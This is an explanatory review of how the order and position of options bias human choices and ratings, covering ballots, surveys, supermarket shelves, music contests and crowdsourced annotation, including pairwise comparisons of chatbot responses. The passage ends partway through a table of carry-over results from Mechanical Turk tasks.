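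Miller and Krosnick studied elections in Ohio, where officials rotate the names so that each candidate comes first in about the same number of precincts, which lets researchers compare a candidate's results under different orders. Candidates received an average of 2.33% more votes when they were listed first than when they were listed last, according to Ohio State University's *New Research Shows Candidate Name Order Will Matter in California Recall Election*. The effect was significant in 48% of the races, nearly always in favour of the first name. An earlier release, Ohio State University's *Candidates Whose Names Are First On Ballot Receive Election Boost*, reports gains of up to 6% in some races and estimates that 3% of the races could have ended differently if every ballot had used the same order.

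Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, found a more consistent advantage in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary, which also rotated names by precinct. Candidates did best when listed first in 71 of 79 contests. If order had no effect, this should happen in at most about half of them. In seven contests, the advantage of being listed first was larger than the winner's margin of victory. MacInnis, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire*, also found that candidates gained from being listed first.

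The evidence is less consistent for well-known candidates in general elections. Krosnick, Miller and Tichy estimated that George W. Bush's share of the vote in California in 2000 was 9.5 percentage points higher where his name was listed first than where it was listed last. But in California's 1998 general election, being listed first gave candidates little systematic advantage, and where order mattered, it helped the last name about as often as the first.

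Order effects seem to be larger in races with obscure candidates. Democracy Docket's *How Ballot Design Impacts Election Results* describes Texas primaries in which order was worth one or two percentage points in prominent races and up to about ten in others. Satisficing predicts this pattern, but the pattern could also appear if voters thought just as carefully in obscure races. A position bias of a given size shifts close choices more than lopsided ones, so it moves many more votes in a race where most people have no strong preference. The results for education are open to a similar doubt, because people with less schooling may have weaker opinions on some of the questions as well as less skill at answering them.

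### Other explanations and awkward results

Memory may also explain why people favour the end of a list they hear. Krosnick and Alwin note that after a long list, people tend to remember the first items, which have had time to enter long-term memory, and the last ones, which are still in short-term memory. People should therefore choose items in the middle less often. Memory cannot explain the results with printed cards, which people could look at while they answered, and it should matter little when there are only two short answers. It may contribute when the answers are complete sentences. In the Gallup experiments, recency was nearly two points greater for complete sentences than for single words.

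Results for older people do not fit either account neatly. Working memory declines with age, so both accounts suggest that older people should show larger order effects. Yet the average effect in the Gallup experiments was 2.07 points for people aged 65 and over and 2.21 for younger people. Bärbel Knäuper's analysis of experiments from the 1970s had found larger effects among older people. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that this earlier result was due to education, because older Americans at that time had less schooling than younger ones and the gap later narrowed. But difficult wording increased recency more among older people, so age may still matter for hard questions.

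Cognitive load could also produce primacy without any wish to save effort. People think longest about the first options, and those thoughts leave less capacity for considering the later ones. Human Factors International, a consultancy, describes a web experiment by Mick Couper and colleagues in which people favoured the first choices they saw but were no more likely to pick "None of the above" when that answer was easiest to see. The consultancy concludes that people were not satisficing, but the result doesn't establish this, because someone who accepts the first tolerable option would rarely get as far as "None of the above". Krosnick and Alwin's theory includes both cognitive load and stopping at the first acceptable option, and the two explanations make similar predictions about which option people will choose. The remedies differ more, since an overloaded annotator might need a shorter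 list, while one who is saving effort might respond to better incentives.

Contrast with the preceding options could also affect how people judge an option in a list. Krosnick and Alwin suggest a similar effect, in which early options set a standard for judging later ones. But reversing a list cannot isolate the effect of contrast, because it changes both an option's place and the options that come before it. Researchers would need to keep an option in the same place while changing what precedes it.

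With so many possible mechanisms, it is easy to explain a result after seeing it. Schwarz, Hippler and Noelle-Neumann (1992), in *A Cognitive Model of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, complained that theories allowed for both primacy and recency without specifying well when to expect each, and that the findings seemed inconsistent. Distinguishing lists people read from lists they hear resolves part of this problem, but it does not explain why many experiments find no effect.

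Order matters less for scales whose options have a natural sequence, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* reviews ten studies that presented such scales in different directions. The average answers differed by less than a fifth of a standard deviation in nine of the studies, and by 0.66 standard deviations in the other. People can probably guess the rest of a familiar scale from its first option, so they have less reason to stop early. The position of the options on the screen can also influence answers, for example by drawing people towards the centre or the edges.

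### When the correct answer always comes first

All of these experiments depend on changing the order, but *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) includes a case where the order stayed fixed. The researchers recruited people online to answer questions from several existing tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The GPQA Diamond source file always stored the correct answer first, and the researchers' interface kept that order. People chose Option 1 in 38.2% of 513 answers to these questions, but in only 20.9% of 1,618 answers to multiple-choice questions from the other tests, where the order was random.

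Option 1 was always correct, so the first figure, 38.2%, is also the proportion of correct answers. It is higher than the 25% expected from random guessing, which could reflect a bias towards Option 1, but some participants may well have found the answers. Although they were not science experts, they could search the internet and use AI tools.

If a fraction k of the answers come from people who know or find the correct option, and the others are guesses that land on Option 1 with probability g, then

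share of Option 1 = k + (1 − k)g.

Very different combinations give the same result:

| Answers based on knowledge (k) | Guesses that land on Option 1 (g) | Share of Option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| 17.6% | 25.0% | 38.2% |
| 21.9% | 20.9% | 38.2% |

In the first row, position bias accounts for the whole excess over 25%. In the second there is no position bias, and in the third, people who guess tend to avoid Option 1. Xu and colleagues interpret the excess as a bias, but consider it too weak to dominate the responses because 38.2% is well below 50%. Neither comparison is enough to establish this, because any knowledge would push the share above 25%, and 50% has no special meaning when there are four options.

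The 20.9% figure from the other tests is also hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues compare it with 25% too, but their multiple-choice questions could have anywhere from two to eleven options. An unbiased guesser would choose Option 1 half the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten, so 20.9% might be above or below chance, depending on how many options the questions had.

Moving the correct answer to another position in the same science questions would help distinguish position bias from knowledge as the cause of the excess choices of Option 1. If position bias caused the whole excess, people would still choose Option 1 about 38% of the time, even though it was now wrong. If knowledge caused it and guesses were unbiased, that share would fall to about 21%.

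## Where an option stands on the page or screen

A shopper in front of a shelf can see every jar at once and consider them in any order. An effect of position must therefore come from the layout itself or from the order in which people happen to look.

In a centre-stage effect, people choose an item more often when it is in the middle of the display. An edge effect is an advantage or disadvantage for items at the ends. The two terms often describe the same data, because any share of choices the middle gains must come from the ends. A left-side or right-side bias is an advantage for items on that side, and it is the only one of these patterns possible with two items side by side, since a pair has no middle.

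Many of the experiments use identical items, which makes position effects easy to measure. If position has no effect, each of four identical items should get about 25% of the choices, so a split too uneven to be chance must be due to position. But position also has its largest effect in these experiments, because the items are equally good.

### Stockings, soup cans and chopsticks

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a well-known position effect that they discovered by accident. In what looked like a consumer survey, they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs got 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices, according to figures that Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, take from a later paper. If position made no difference,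 a split this uneven would occur only once or twice in a hundred such surveys. In another survey, 378 people compared four different nightgowns and also favoured the one on the far right.

Nobody gave position as a reason for their choice. When the interviewer asked whether it could have influenced them, almost everyone said no. Asking annotators to explain their choices is therefore unlikely to reveal a position effect.

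Christenfeld (1995), in *Choices from Identical Options*, found instead that shoppers mostly took products from the middle. Christenfeld inspected supermarket shelves in southern California that held several rows of the same product, and counted how many items had been taken from each row. People also avoided the ends when they chose a bathroom stall or marked a box on a questionnaire. Shaw et al. (2000), in *Centrality preferences in choices among similar options*, also found a preference for the middle. With three highlighter pens and three copies of a survey, 68% of people took the middle one, and with three chairs, 71% did. Some of the rows of chairs had a backpack on an end seat.

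Nakajima and colleagues repeated the shelf study in three Japanese supermarkets and found a bias to the right instead. They also found a bias to the right in a campus cafeteria, where customers took chopsticks from three adjacent bins.

| Items | Number of rows or bins | Share of choices, from left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Stockings | 4 | 12%, 17%, 31%, 40% |
| California shelves | 4 | 71% for the middle two together |
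| Japanese shelves | 4 | 21%, 23%, 27%, 29% |
| California shelves | 3 | 52% for the middle |
| Japanese shelves | 3 | 30%, 34%, 36% |
| Chopsticks | 3 | 24%, 31%, 46% |
| Japanese shelves | 2 | 46%, 54% |

The Japanese shelf figures are less certain than the counts suggest. The 1,358 choices from two rows, for example, were missing items rather than shoppers, so someone who took three packets from one row counted three times. The chopstick figures are averages of students' guesses from photographs of the bins. Neither caveat explains why Californians preferred the middle so strongly and Japanese shoppers did not. Nakajima and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that the Japanese shoppers were in more of a hurry. In one experiment they cite, passersby favoured the right-hand pair of socks only under time pressure. They also cite shelf studies that found no horizontal effect.

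### Reach, gaze and beliefs about the middle

People may take what is easiest to reach. Most people are right-handed, so this would often be the item on the right. An earlier experiment by Nakajima and other colleagues tested this idea in a mock shop, where each shelf held four identical objects in a row. The researchers put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each participant's arms to influence which hand they used, under the pretext of monitoring their reactions. People who used their right hand took 62% of their items from the far right and 8% from the far left. Those who used their left hand took 7% from the far right and 63% from the far left. The middle two positions together accounted for only 30% in each group.

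This is strong evidence that reach can cause a bias to one side, but people also prefer the middle when they have nothing to reach for. In a 2012 study by Rodway, Schepman and Lambert, summarised in The Psychologist, people choosing between five pictures in a row picked the central one about 23% of the time, against 20% expected by chance. People also favoured the central item when the pictures were in a column, and when they chose between five identical pairs of white socks pinned one above another. Rodway, Schepman and Thoma (2016), in *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference*, add that all the participants in the row experiment were right-handed, so reach should have favoured the rightmost picture.

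Another possibility is that people choose the middle item because they look at it more. Atalay, Bodur and Rasolofoarison (2012) used eye-tracking to show that people look first at the middle of a row of products. Rodway and colleagues point out that the middle item kept its advantage when Atalay and colleagues moved the whole display to the viewer's left or right. The effect therefore depends on an item's position in the row, not on whether it is straight ahead of the viewer.

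If looking causes choosing, people should more often choose the items they look at more, but the results conflict. Kreplin, Thoma and Rodway (2014), in *Looking behaviour and preference for artworks*, showed 50 people three paintings side by side. People looked more at the central and left paintings but did not choose them correspondingly more often. Lo and Tsang, in *Best Thing Is Always in the Middle?*, had 30 students choose from five similar items and found that looking was associated with preference. This doesn't show that looking caused the preference, because people may look longer at an item once they have started to prefer it.

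*Position-based beliefs* (Valenzuela and Raghubir, 2009) proposes that people choose the middle item because they believe shops put the most popular products there. In five studies, the preference for the middle grew when people had to consider what others would like. It shrank when the layout carried no information about the products, or when people had their own tastes in mind. *Center of Inattention* (Raghubir and Valenzuela, 2006) had earlier suggested that people can rely on such a belief instead of evidence. It argues that when people have to eliminate members of a group, they overlook mistakes by whoever is in the middle because they assume that important people sit there.

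If people choose the middle item because they believe the best items are in the middle, they should not favor it when every item is bad. Rodway and colleagues tested this prediction with data from Li and Epley (2009), whose participants chose a face or a painting from three that they saw together.

| Items | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good faces or paintings | 26 | 44 | 27 |
| Bad faces or paintings | 23 | 28 | 45 |

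People favoured the middle item among good items but not among bad ones. Kreplin and colleagues likewise found a centre-stage effect only for pleasant artworks, and only when all three artworks were identical. In the 2012 picture study, the effect disappeared when people were asked which picture they liked least.

Rodway and colleagues conclude that belief explains the middle preference better than reach does. The evidence against reach is good, since a bad painting is no harder to point to than a good one, but the evidence against gaze is less decisive. Perhaps looking at an item for longer makes both its merits and its faults count for more, as a greater weight does in the sensation-weighting model. If so, the middle item should be unpopular in a bad set. It got 29% of the choices there, which is below a third but well within the range of chance. A belief about the middle also does not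 explain why people preferred the bad item on the right.

Rodway and colleagues mention a reviewer's suggestion that people may choose the middle item as a compromise, because those who read from left to right find the left item first, while right-handed people find the right item easier to take. If so, left-handed people who read from left to right should prefer the left item, because both influences would favour it.

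### Why menus and shelves give different results

Yigal Attali, a student of the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, found that people who guess on multiple-choice tests tend to choose middle answers, and that test writers tend to put the correct answer there. For some years Bar-Hillel thought that people generally prefer the middle when they can see all the options. Then another of her students, Eran Dayan, moved dishes and drinks around on menus in a laboratory and in a working restaurant, and found that customers were slightly more likely to order an item from the beginning or end of the list.

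Bar-Hillel (2019), in *Why Didn't I See It Earlier?*, describes how she reconciled these results. Diners can see a whole menu at once but have to read it one item at a time, so position on the page becomes position in time. Shoppers choosing among twenty identical cereal boxes, by contrast, don't need to read each one. Position effects also depend on whether the choice is part of a game with someone else. Her 2015 review, *Position Effects in Choice From Simultaneous Displays*, led to four categories, which the Association for Psychological Science sets out in *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice*.

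| Kind of choice | Example | Usual advantage | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other player, no need to read each item | Cereal on a shelf | Middle | Easier to reach, or seems more typical |
| No other player, items read one by one | Restaurant menu | Beginning and end | People remember these items better |
| Cooperation with another person | Choosing a place to meet | An end, often the first | It stands out, so both people may think of it |
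| Competition with another person | Guessing on a test | Middle | The ends seem too obvious as hiding places |

This explains why middle answers can be popular on a test while middle dishes are unpopular on a menu, even though people read both lists. It explains other cases less well. Japanese and Californian shelves fall into the same category but gave different results. On ballots, the first name usually has the advantage, but memory alone would also help the last name. Memory is a doubtful explanation for menus too, since diners can look back at the list. If diners stopped at the first acceptable dish, that would help dishes at the top of the menu but not those at the bottom.

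Bar-Hillel developed the categories to explain results she already knew, so new predictions would test them better. She expects, for example, that people would favour the edges in one of Valenzuela and Raghubir's tasks if they said their choice aloud instead of reaching or pointing. Nobody had tried this when Rodway and colleagues replied in 2016.

### Two responses side by side

In Bar-Hillel's scheme, annotators who compare two chatbot responses are doing something like reading a menu, which should favour options at the beginning and end of the list. With only two responses, one is at the beginning and the other is at the end, so the scheme doesn't indicate which will benefit. Bar-Hillel leaves the two-option case as a question for students at the end of her 2019 chapter.

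Experiments on pairs have mostly used much simpler material. A space-order effect is a systematic tendency to over- or underestimate the left of two simultaneous stimuli relative to the right. Patching, Englund and Hellström (2008) looked for one in *Time- and Space-Order Effects in Timed Brightness Discrimination of Paired Visual Stimuli*. They showed 40 people two spots of light for a fifth of a second, between 1 and 8 centimetres apart, and each person judged which spot was brighter 1,600 times. The left and right spots had nearly equal weight in these judgments at every distance. When another 40 people saw the spots one after the other, the second had significantly more weight at every time interval.

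Equal weights still allow a constant preference for one side. People chose the spot on the right about 52% of the time when the spots were closest together, and the spot on the left about 54% of the time when they were farthest apart. At the largest distance, the fitted constant was 0.20 in favour of the left, with a standard error of 0.11, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The later study by Patching and colleagues covered size as well as brightness and reported order effects that changed with the magnitude of the stimuli and the separation between them, so the result for brightness may not apply to other judgments.

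People tend to pay slightly more attention to the left side of space, which is one reason to expect a small advantage for the option on the left. Patching and colleagues cite an experiment in which people compared pairs of shaded bars and tended to judge the bar with its dark end on the left as darker. They also cite a 1931 experiment in which people more often chose the right half of a divided disk as brighter. Any leftward attention is therefore too weak to determine every comparison, even when people see the stimuli only briefly.

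Long responses take minutes to read, and the explanations for shelves and pictures give little guidance about them:

- The centre of the screen is usually the gap between the responses, so looking more at the centre helps neither.
- A belief that the best items are in the middle does not apply. Annotators might have a similar belief about the left or right, but they have less reason to rely on it if they know that the order is random.
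- Reach matters little when the task is to click one of two buttons, unless the pointer starts much closer to one of them.
- Leftward attention would favour the left response in any language, but annotators have plenty of time to look at both sides.
- Reading direction probably matters most, because it determines which response most people read first. In an English interface this would usually be the left one, and in an Arabic interface it might be the right one.

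Reading order alone does not determine which response gains. Satisficing would favour the response the annotator reads first. An annotator who shops around, as Nisbett and Wilson suggested their passersby did, will favour the one they read last. Under the sensation-weighting model, either could gain, depending on how good the pair is.

Side and reading order can also work against each other. Let λ be the advantage, in log-odds, of being on the left, and ρ the advantage of being read first. If everyone reads the left response first, then

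P(left chosen) = σ(Δ + λ + ρ).

The position term δ is now the sum λ + ρ. Swapping the responses lets a project estimate this sum, but not λ and ρ separately. For example, if λ is 0.2 and ρ is −0.2, they cancel and the project will find no position effect. If it then stacks the responses vertically for people who work on phones, λ no longer applies. Leaving aside any effect of being higher on the screen, the response that people read first will then win only 45% of choices between equally good responses.

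Researchers could separate the effect of side (λ) from the effect of reading order (ρ) by hiding one response until the annotator has read the other, and varying at random which side appears first. If Δ is the preference due to the responses themselves, the log-odds of choosing the left response would be Δ + λ + ρ when the left appears first and Δ + λ − ρ when the right does, so half the difference is ρ. Swapping the responses between sides as well would reverse the sign of Δ, so averaging the log-odds over both arrangements and both orders would give λ.

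This would still not show what annotators do when they are free to read as they like, such as how often they start on the left, reread the first response, or skim the second because the first was good enough. The experiments with stockings, shelves, paintings and spots of light can't show this either. Eye-tracking, or a record of how long each response was on the screen, would help.

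## Place in a sequence: competitions, auditions and items rated one at a time

Judges at a piano competition hear each player once, in an order they cannot change, and may have to decide on a score before the next player begins. Their scores can show a serial position effect, in which a player's place in the sequence affects the score.

Late performers may score higher because they are better, rather than because they go late. Gymnastics coaches deliberately save their best performer for last, according to Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*. Contests that draw the running order by lot are natural experiments. Their late performers should be as talented on average as their early ones, so a consistent difference in results over many contests must come from the order.

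### Contests with a drawn running order

The Queen Elisabeth competition, a classical music contest in Belgium, attracts about 40 violinists or 85 pianists each time. Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996), in *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, studied results from 1951 to 1993 and found a statistically significant bias against musicians who played early.

Ginsburgh and Van Ours, in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used this bias to study careers. Pianists who score highly tend to be successful later, either because the score helps them or because they are better pianists. The draw for playing order affects a pianist's score but not their ability, so if pianists with a lucky draw go on to have better careers, the score is the likely reason. Using eleven consecutive competitions, they concluded that a high score does help, which means that playing order can affect a musician's career for years.

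Bruine de Bruin (2005), in *Save the last dance for me*, studied the Eurovision Song Contest, where judges scored each song immediately in some years and scored them all at the end in others. Later songs received higher ratings under both procedures. So did later performances in figure skating, where judges score each performance as it ends. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, cite an estimate that skating one place later improves a skater's result by about two percentile points on average. However, CBS News notes that skaters with better scores in the first round traditionally perform later in the second, so a late place in that round partly reflects ability.

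Newer Eurovision data allow a comparison between experts and the public. In *Order effects in the results of song contests*, Antipov and Pokryshevskaya (2017) analysed the 101 songs in the finals of 2009 to 2012, when organisers still drew the order by lot and published the jury and public results separately. They also analysed 12 years of New Wave, a contest for young pop singers. It has three rounds a year, the singers perform in an order drawn by lot, and judges hold up a score card after each song.

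| Contest and judges | Results analysed | Correlation between later place and better rank | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurovision, professional juries | 101 | 0.140 | 0.081 |
| Eurovision, public vote | 101 | 0.205 | 0.020 |
| New Wave, expert judges | 576 | 0.188 | below 0.001 |

The Eurovision and New Wave correlations are similar, although Antipov and Pokryshevskaya describe the Eurovision evidence as ambiguous and the New Wave evidence as clear. The main difference is that New Wave provided almost six times as many results. In a 25-song final, the public-vote correlation would mean an average gain of about five places from singing last rather than first, although the data are compatible with anything from almost none to about nine. In New Wave, with about 16 singers per round, the gain would be nearly three places. Order explains only about 4% of the variation in New Wave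 ranks.

The New Wave result needs some caution. In 2013 the correlation was 0.621, which Antipov and Pokryshevskaya call suspiciously strong, and without that year the overall correlation falls to 0.149. The same singers appear in several rounds, so the 576 results are not all independent. The effect was about the same in all three rounds, and it remained when Antipov and Pokryshevskaya left out whoever sang first, so it does not come only from a handicap for the opening act.

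*Expert judgment versus public opinion* (Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra, 2003) found that the results of Eurovision's national finals depended less on factors unrelated to quality when experts judged them than when the public did. In the later data, however, the difference in how much order affected juries and the public was well within the range of chance.

Even when the order is drawn at random, an order effect may not come from the judges. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya point out that later singers may watch the earlier ones and try harder. In television contests where producers choose the order, they have a reason to save strong acts for the end. Page and Page (2010), in *Last shall be first*, found that later singers tended to do better in the Idol series, but such results are harder to interpret without a draw. Eurovision's producers have set the running order since 2013, so Antipov and Pokryshevskaya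 ended their analysis at 2012.

In *Order in Choice* (Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, 2009), people tasted two to five samples of the same wine, one after another, and then chose their favourite. Because the samples were identical, their choices could not reflect differences in quality, or in effort as they might with human contestants. The first sample had a large advantage. People who knew a lot about wine also favoured the last sample in the longer sequences. Mantonakis and colleagues suggest that tasters compare each new wine with their current favourite and are biased in their choice between the two. Choosing one favourite at the end may therefore favour the first item, even though scoring every item often favours later ones.

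### Memory, comparison and calibration

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for serial position effects in ratings, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Who should benefit from a late place | When the effect should occur |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The last few items, but the first few should benefit too | When judges score at the end |
| Comparison with earlier items | Items with distinctive merits; items with distinctive faults should suffer | When judges have already seen other items |
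| Calibration | Good items; poor items should suffer | When judges expect more items |

People tend to remember the first and last items better, which could raise those items' ratings and may also affect choices from spoken lists. But this does not explain why ratings would rise steadily from the first position to the last, or why they would rise when judges score each performance immediately. In *Save the last dance for me*, Bruine de Bruin suggests that judges form their impressions as they go, even when they report them only at the end. Hoffmann and Hosch, in *Predicting serial position effects and judgment errors in retrospective evaluations*, also note recent doubts about whether the experiences people recall predict their overall ratings.

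The comparison explanation applies psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of distinctive features, already mentioned for pairs of words, to performances. In a contest, the features of the current performance count most. Finalists in a major contest have more distinctive merits than faults, so this favours later performers, though it should favour earlier ones in a contest full of poor performers. The effect of the immediately preceding item is a narrower question, but it also depends on what the judge has already seen.

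Calibration means working out how performances correspond to points on a scale. A professor who gives the first student an A may have no higher grade left for a much better student later. Unkelbach and Memmert argue that judges therefore avoid extreme grades at the start so that they don't have to be inconsistent later. A good student examined first is more likely to get a B, and a poor one is more likely to avoid an F.

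In two experiments, 85 students and 16 professors graded videotaped oral exams in series of six. The same performances appeared first for some judges and fifth for others, so the examinees could not have affected the result by trying harder. Good performances never received an A when graded first, but received one 11.5% of the time when graded fifth. Poor performances received an F 22.4% of the time when graded first and 30.6% when graded fifth. The pattern appeared among both students and professors, so experience in grading did not remove it.

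This is hard to explain by memory or a habit of becoming more generous. It fits both calibration and comparison, because a judge scoring the fifth performance has already seen four and will probably see another. To separate the two, Fasold, Memmert and Unkelbach (2012), in *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, had judges rate a single gymnastics performance as bad, average or good. Of the 21 judges who expected only one performance, 12 chose "bad" or "good". Of the 20 who expected eight, only 5 did. No judge had seen an earlier performance in the experiment, so comparison within the series cannot explain the difference.

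With so few judges, though, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The gap could also have another explanation. Judges who expected eight gymnasts may have taken "good" to mean good for that group, while those who expected one may have compared the performance with gymnastics in general. The first group would then have had less information to judge by, whether or not they worried about consistency.

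A study of football referees gives some support to the idea that people judge items differently when they treat them as a series. Referees from the German Football Association decided whether each of ten fouls deserved a yellow card. Experts had chosen fouls with about a 50% chance of justifying one. Referees who saw the fouls in the chronological order of a game gave cards for 36.4% of them, compared with 47.3% for referees who judged each foul separately in random order. The two groups also saw the fouls in different orders, which could explain some or all of the difference.

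Unkelbach and Memmert also discuss the decision by sampling model, which makes the same prediction as calibration but doesn't require referees to want to be consistent. In this model, a referee judges a foul by how it ranks among other fouls he or she recalls. At the start of a game, the referee recalls fouls from a whole career, including some terrible ones, so a bad foul does not seem exceptional. Later, the referee recalls mostly fouls from the current game, so the same foul may be the worst of them.

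The evidence on scoring at the end is mixed too. If early caution causes the effect, scoring everyone at the end should remove it, and Unkelbach and Memmert report preliminary evidence that it does. But Eurovision ratings rose with position even when judges scored at the end. As Unkelbach and Memmert acknowledge, judges may form cautious opinions of the early performers and not revise them enough.

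### A model of sequential scoring

Wang and Pananjady developed a model that leads to early caution without assuming any wish to be consistent. The judge places each item by comparing it with the items seen so far:

1. The judge sees item number t in the sequence.
2. The judge ranks it among the t items seen so far, counting from the worst. This is its relative rank, r.
3. The judge gives it the score r/(t + 1), plus some random error.

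The first item always has a relative rank of 1, so apart from error it scores 1/2 however good it is. The second scores 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. As an item's position t increases, its score approaches its true percentile.

Wang and Pananjady prove that if all orders are equally likely and the judge knows only how the items so far compare, r/(t + 1) is the estimate of an item's final standing with the smallest expected squared error. Even a perfectly conscientious judge would therefore produce a serial position effect.

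The scores can put items in the wrong order even when the judge makes no mistakes. For example, five circles could appear in the following sequence, with 1 as the smallest and 5 as the largest:

| Position | True rank | Relative rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Second | 3 | 2 of 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Third | 4 | 3 of 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Fourth | 5 | 4 of 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
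| Fifth | 2 | 2 of 5 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The last circle is larger than the first but gets a lower score, because the judge scored the first before knowing that it was small. Wang and Pananjady showed this sequence to 50 people recruited online. Afterwards, 25 correctly remembered that the last circle was larger, but 16 of those 25 had not given it the higher score. When another 50 people saw the sequence with the first and last circles swapped, 49 scored the two in the correct order.

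In their main experiment, 240 people rated five circles one at a time, placing each in one of ten bins, from the smallest 10% of the set to the largest 10%. They knew there would be five circles and could not go back, and their pay depended on accuracy. The researchers assigned two people to each of the 120 possible orders, so every circle appeared equally often in every position.

The two smallest circles received lower scores the later they appeared. The largest received higher scores, although its rise was less steep. This is roughly what the model predicts. Averaged over all 120 orders, its scores without random error would be:

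| Circle | In first position | In third position | In fifth position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Largest | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

A constant bonus for each position cannot reproduce this pattern. If an item's score were its quality plus an amount b for its position, in the same way that δ adds a constant to a comparison, moving from first to fifth would change every item's score by the same amount. But the largest circle's score rises by 0.33 and the smallest circle's falls by 0.33. The best value of b would be zero in every position, because the average of all five circles is always 0.50, and a researcher who compared average scores by position would find no effect. The scores spread further apart in later positions, so a statistical model would need to multiply the differences between items by an amount that grows with position.

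This also limits what we can learn from the song contests. A correlation between running order and rank combines strong and weak singers. If singing late helps the strong ones and hurts the weak ones, the correlation will understate how much order matters to both.

Real judges, however, bring expectations to the first item they rate. People gave larger circles higher scores even when those circles came first. Wang and Pananjady suggest that people took cues from shapes in the instructions and from the size of their screens. In another experiment, people who saw the five largest of ten circles twice rated them 7.94 out of 10 on average the first time and 6.78 the second. People who had seen the five smallest circles first rated the same large ones 8.99. Both groups adjusted the scale to what they had seen, but people with no prior expectations would have had no reason to rate the large circles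 as high as 7.94 the first time.

### Correcting the scores

If judges score as the model describes, a researcher can infer the ranking from the scores. Wang and Pananjady's algorithm starts with an empty list and takes the items in the order the judge saw them. For item t, it finds the relative rank r for which r/(t + 1) is closest to the score, then inserts the item at that rank.

In the worked example, the first four circles enter the list in the order they appeared. The fifth has a score of 0.33, which matches 2/6, so the algorithm inserts it in second place, just above the first circle. The resulting order is correct, although the raw scores had put the fifth circle last. But if the judge had given the fifth circle a noisier score of 0.45, the closest match would have been 3/6, and the algorithm would have placed it one position too high.

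When Wang and Pananjady simulated judges who followed the model, the algorithm recovered the ranking better than the raw scores did, especially for early items and when the random error was small. It did worse on the data from their main experiment. The raw scores already ranked the five circles fairly well, and the algorithm overcorrected because it assumed the first score carried no information.

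To allow for prior knowledge, a second version of the algorithm treats the judge as having already seen n₀ imaginary items, and replaces r/(t + 1) with r/(n₀ + t + 1). A larger n₀ represents a more experienced judge and makes the correction smaller. With a suitable n₀, the algorithm beat the raw scores in both the ten-circle experiment and the experiment with the misleading five-circle sequence. In the ten-circle experiment, values of 5 and 10 worked well, but 0 still gave large errors.

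Choosing n₀ is difficult when nobody knows the correct ranking. Wang and Pananjady suggest that if two judges see the same items in the same order, a researcher could choose the n₀ that brings their corrected rankings closest together, but they have not developed or tested this method. They also assume one true ranking exists, which is reasonable for circles but much less so for songs or chatbot responses. For now, they recommend using the corrected ranking as a check, so that a hiring panel, for example, would look again at a candidate if the corrected ranking disagreed with the raw scores.

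## How the previous item changes the next judgment

Carry-over is the effect of one item on the score given to the next. It can pull that score towards the previous one (assimilation) or push it away (contrast). Random ordering doesn't prevent this. When violinists in a competition draw lots, each has the same chance of playing late, but somebody still has to play straight after the strongest player.

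The previous item's quality and its label can have separate effects on the next judgment. A brilliant essay may make the next one seem dull, while the high mark the reader just gave it raises the next mark. Good items mostly get good labels, so the two effects are hard to tell apart and can cancel out.

### Regressing each judgment on the one before

The usual test predicts each judgment from the previous one:

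Yₜ = β₀ + β₁Yₜ₋₁ + β₂Qₜ + error.

Yₜ is an annotator's label or score for item t, Yₜ₋₁ is the one they gave the previous item, and Qₜ is a measure of the current item's quality, such as an expert's label. A positive β₁ suggests assimilation and a negative β₁ suggests contrast. For yes-or-no labels, the left-hand side is often the log-odds of a yes.

The order of the items can produce a positive β₁ without any carry-over. For example, if a perfectly accurate reader gets five good essays followed by five bad ones, they pass 80% of the essays that follow a pass and none that follow a fail. The reader seems to be repeating labels only because the essays were sorted. A milder version occurs when items from one topic or source are grouped together. Controlling for quality removes the problem only if the measure of quality is accurate. Shuffling a large stack is more reliable, because one essay's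 quality then gives no information about the next one's.

Shuffling does not remove all false signals. In a small batch with a fixed mix of items, a good item leaves fewer good ones to come, which makes β₁ negative. Differences between annotators make it positive. If half of them approve 80% of items and the other half approve 20%, the pooled data will show approvals 68% of the time after an approval and 32% after a rejection, even if the previous item influences nobody. A standard that drifts slowly also makes β₁ positive, because neighbouring judgments are similarly strict.

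Giving each annotator a separate constant in the regression accounts for differences in generosity, but it pushes β₁ slightly below zero when there are few decisions per person. An alternative is to control for each annotator's approval rate, calculated without the current decision.

### Labels from online workers

*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) applied this test to four language tasks. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged whether one sentence followed from another, which of two events happened first, how strongly news headlines expressed various emotions, and how much of a text's meaning a translation had kept.

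| Task | Answer | β₁, more accurate workers | β₁, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | One of two labels | −0.169 | −0.192 (all except workers who gave one label throughout) |
| Order of events | One of two labels | −0.567 | −0.511 (all except workers who gave one label throughout) |
| Emotion in headlines | Numerical scales | −0.01 | −0.04 (less accurate workers) |
| Translation quality | 100-point slider | +0.030 | +0.192 (workers who failed quality checks) |

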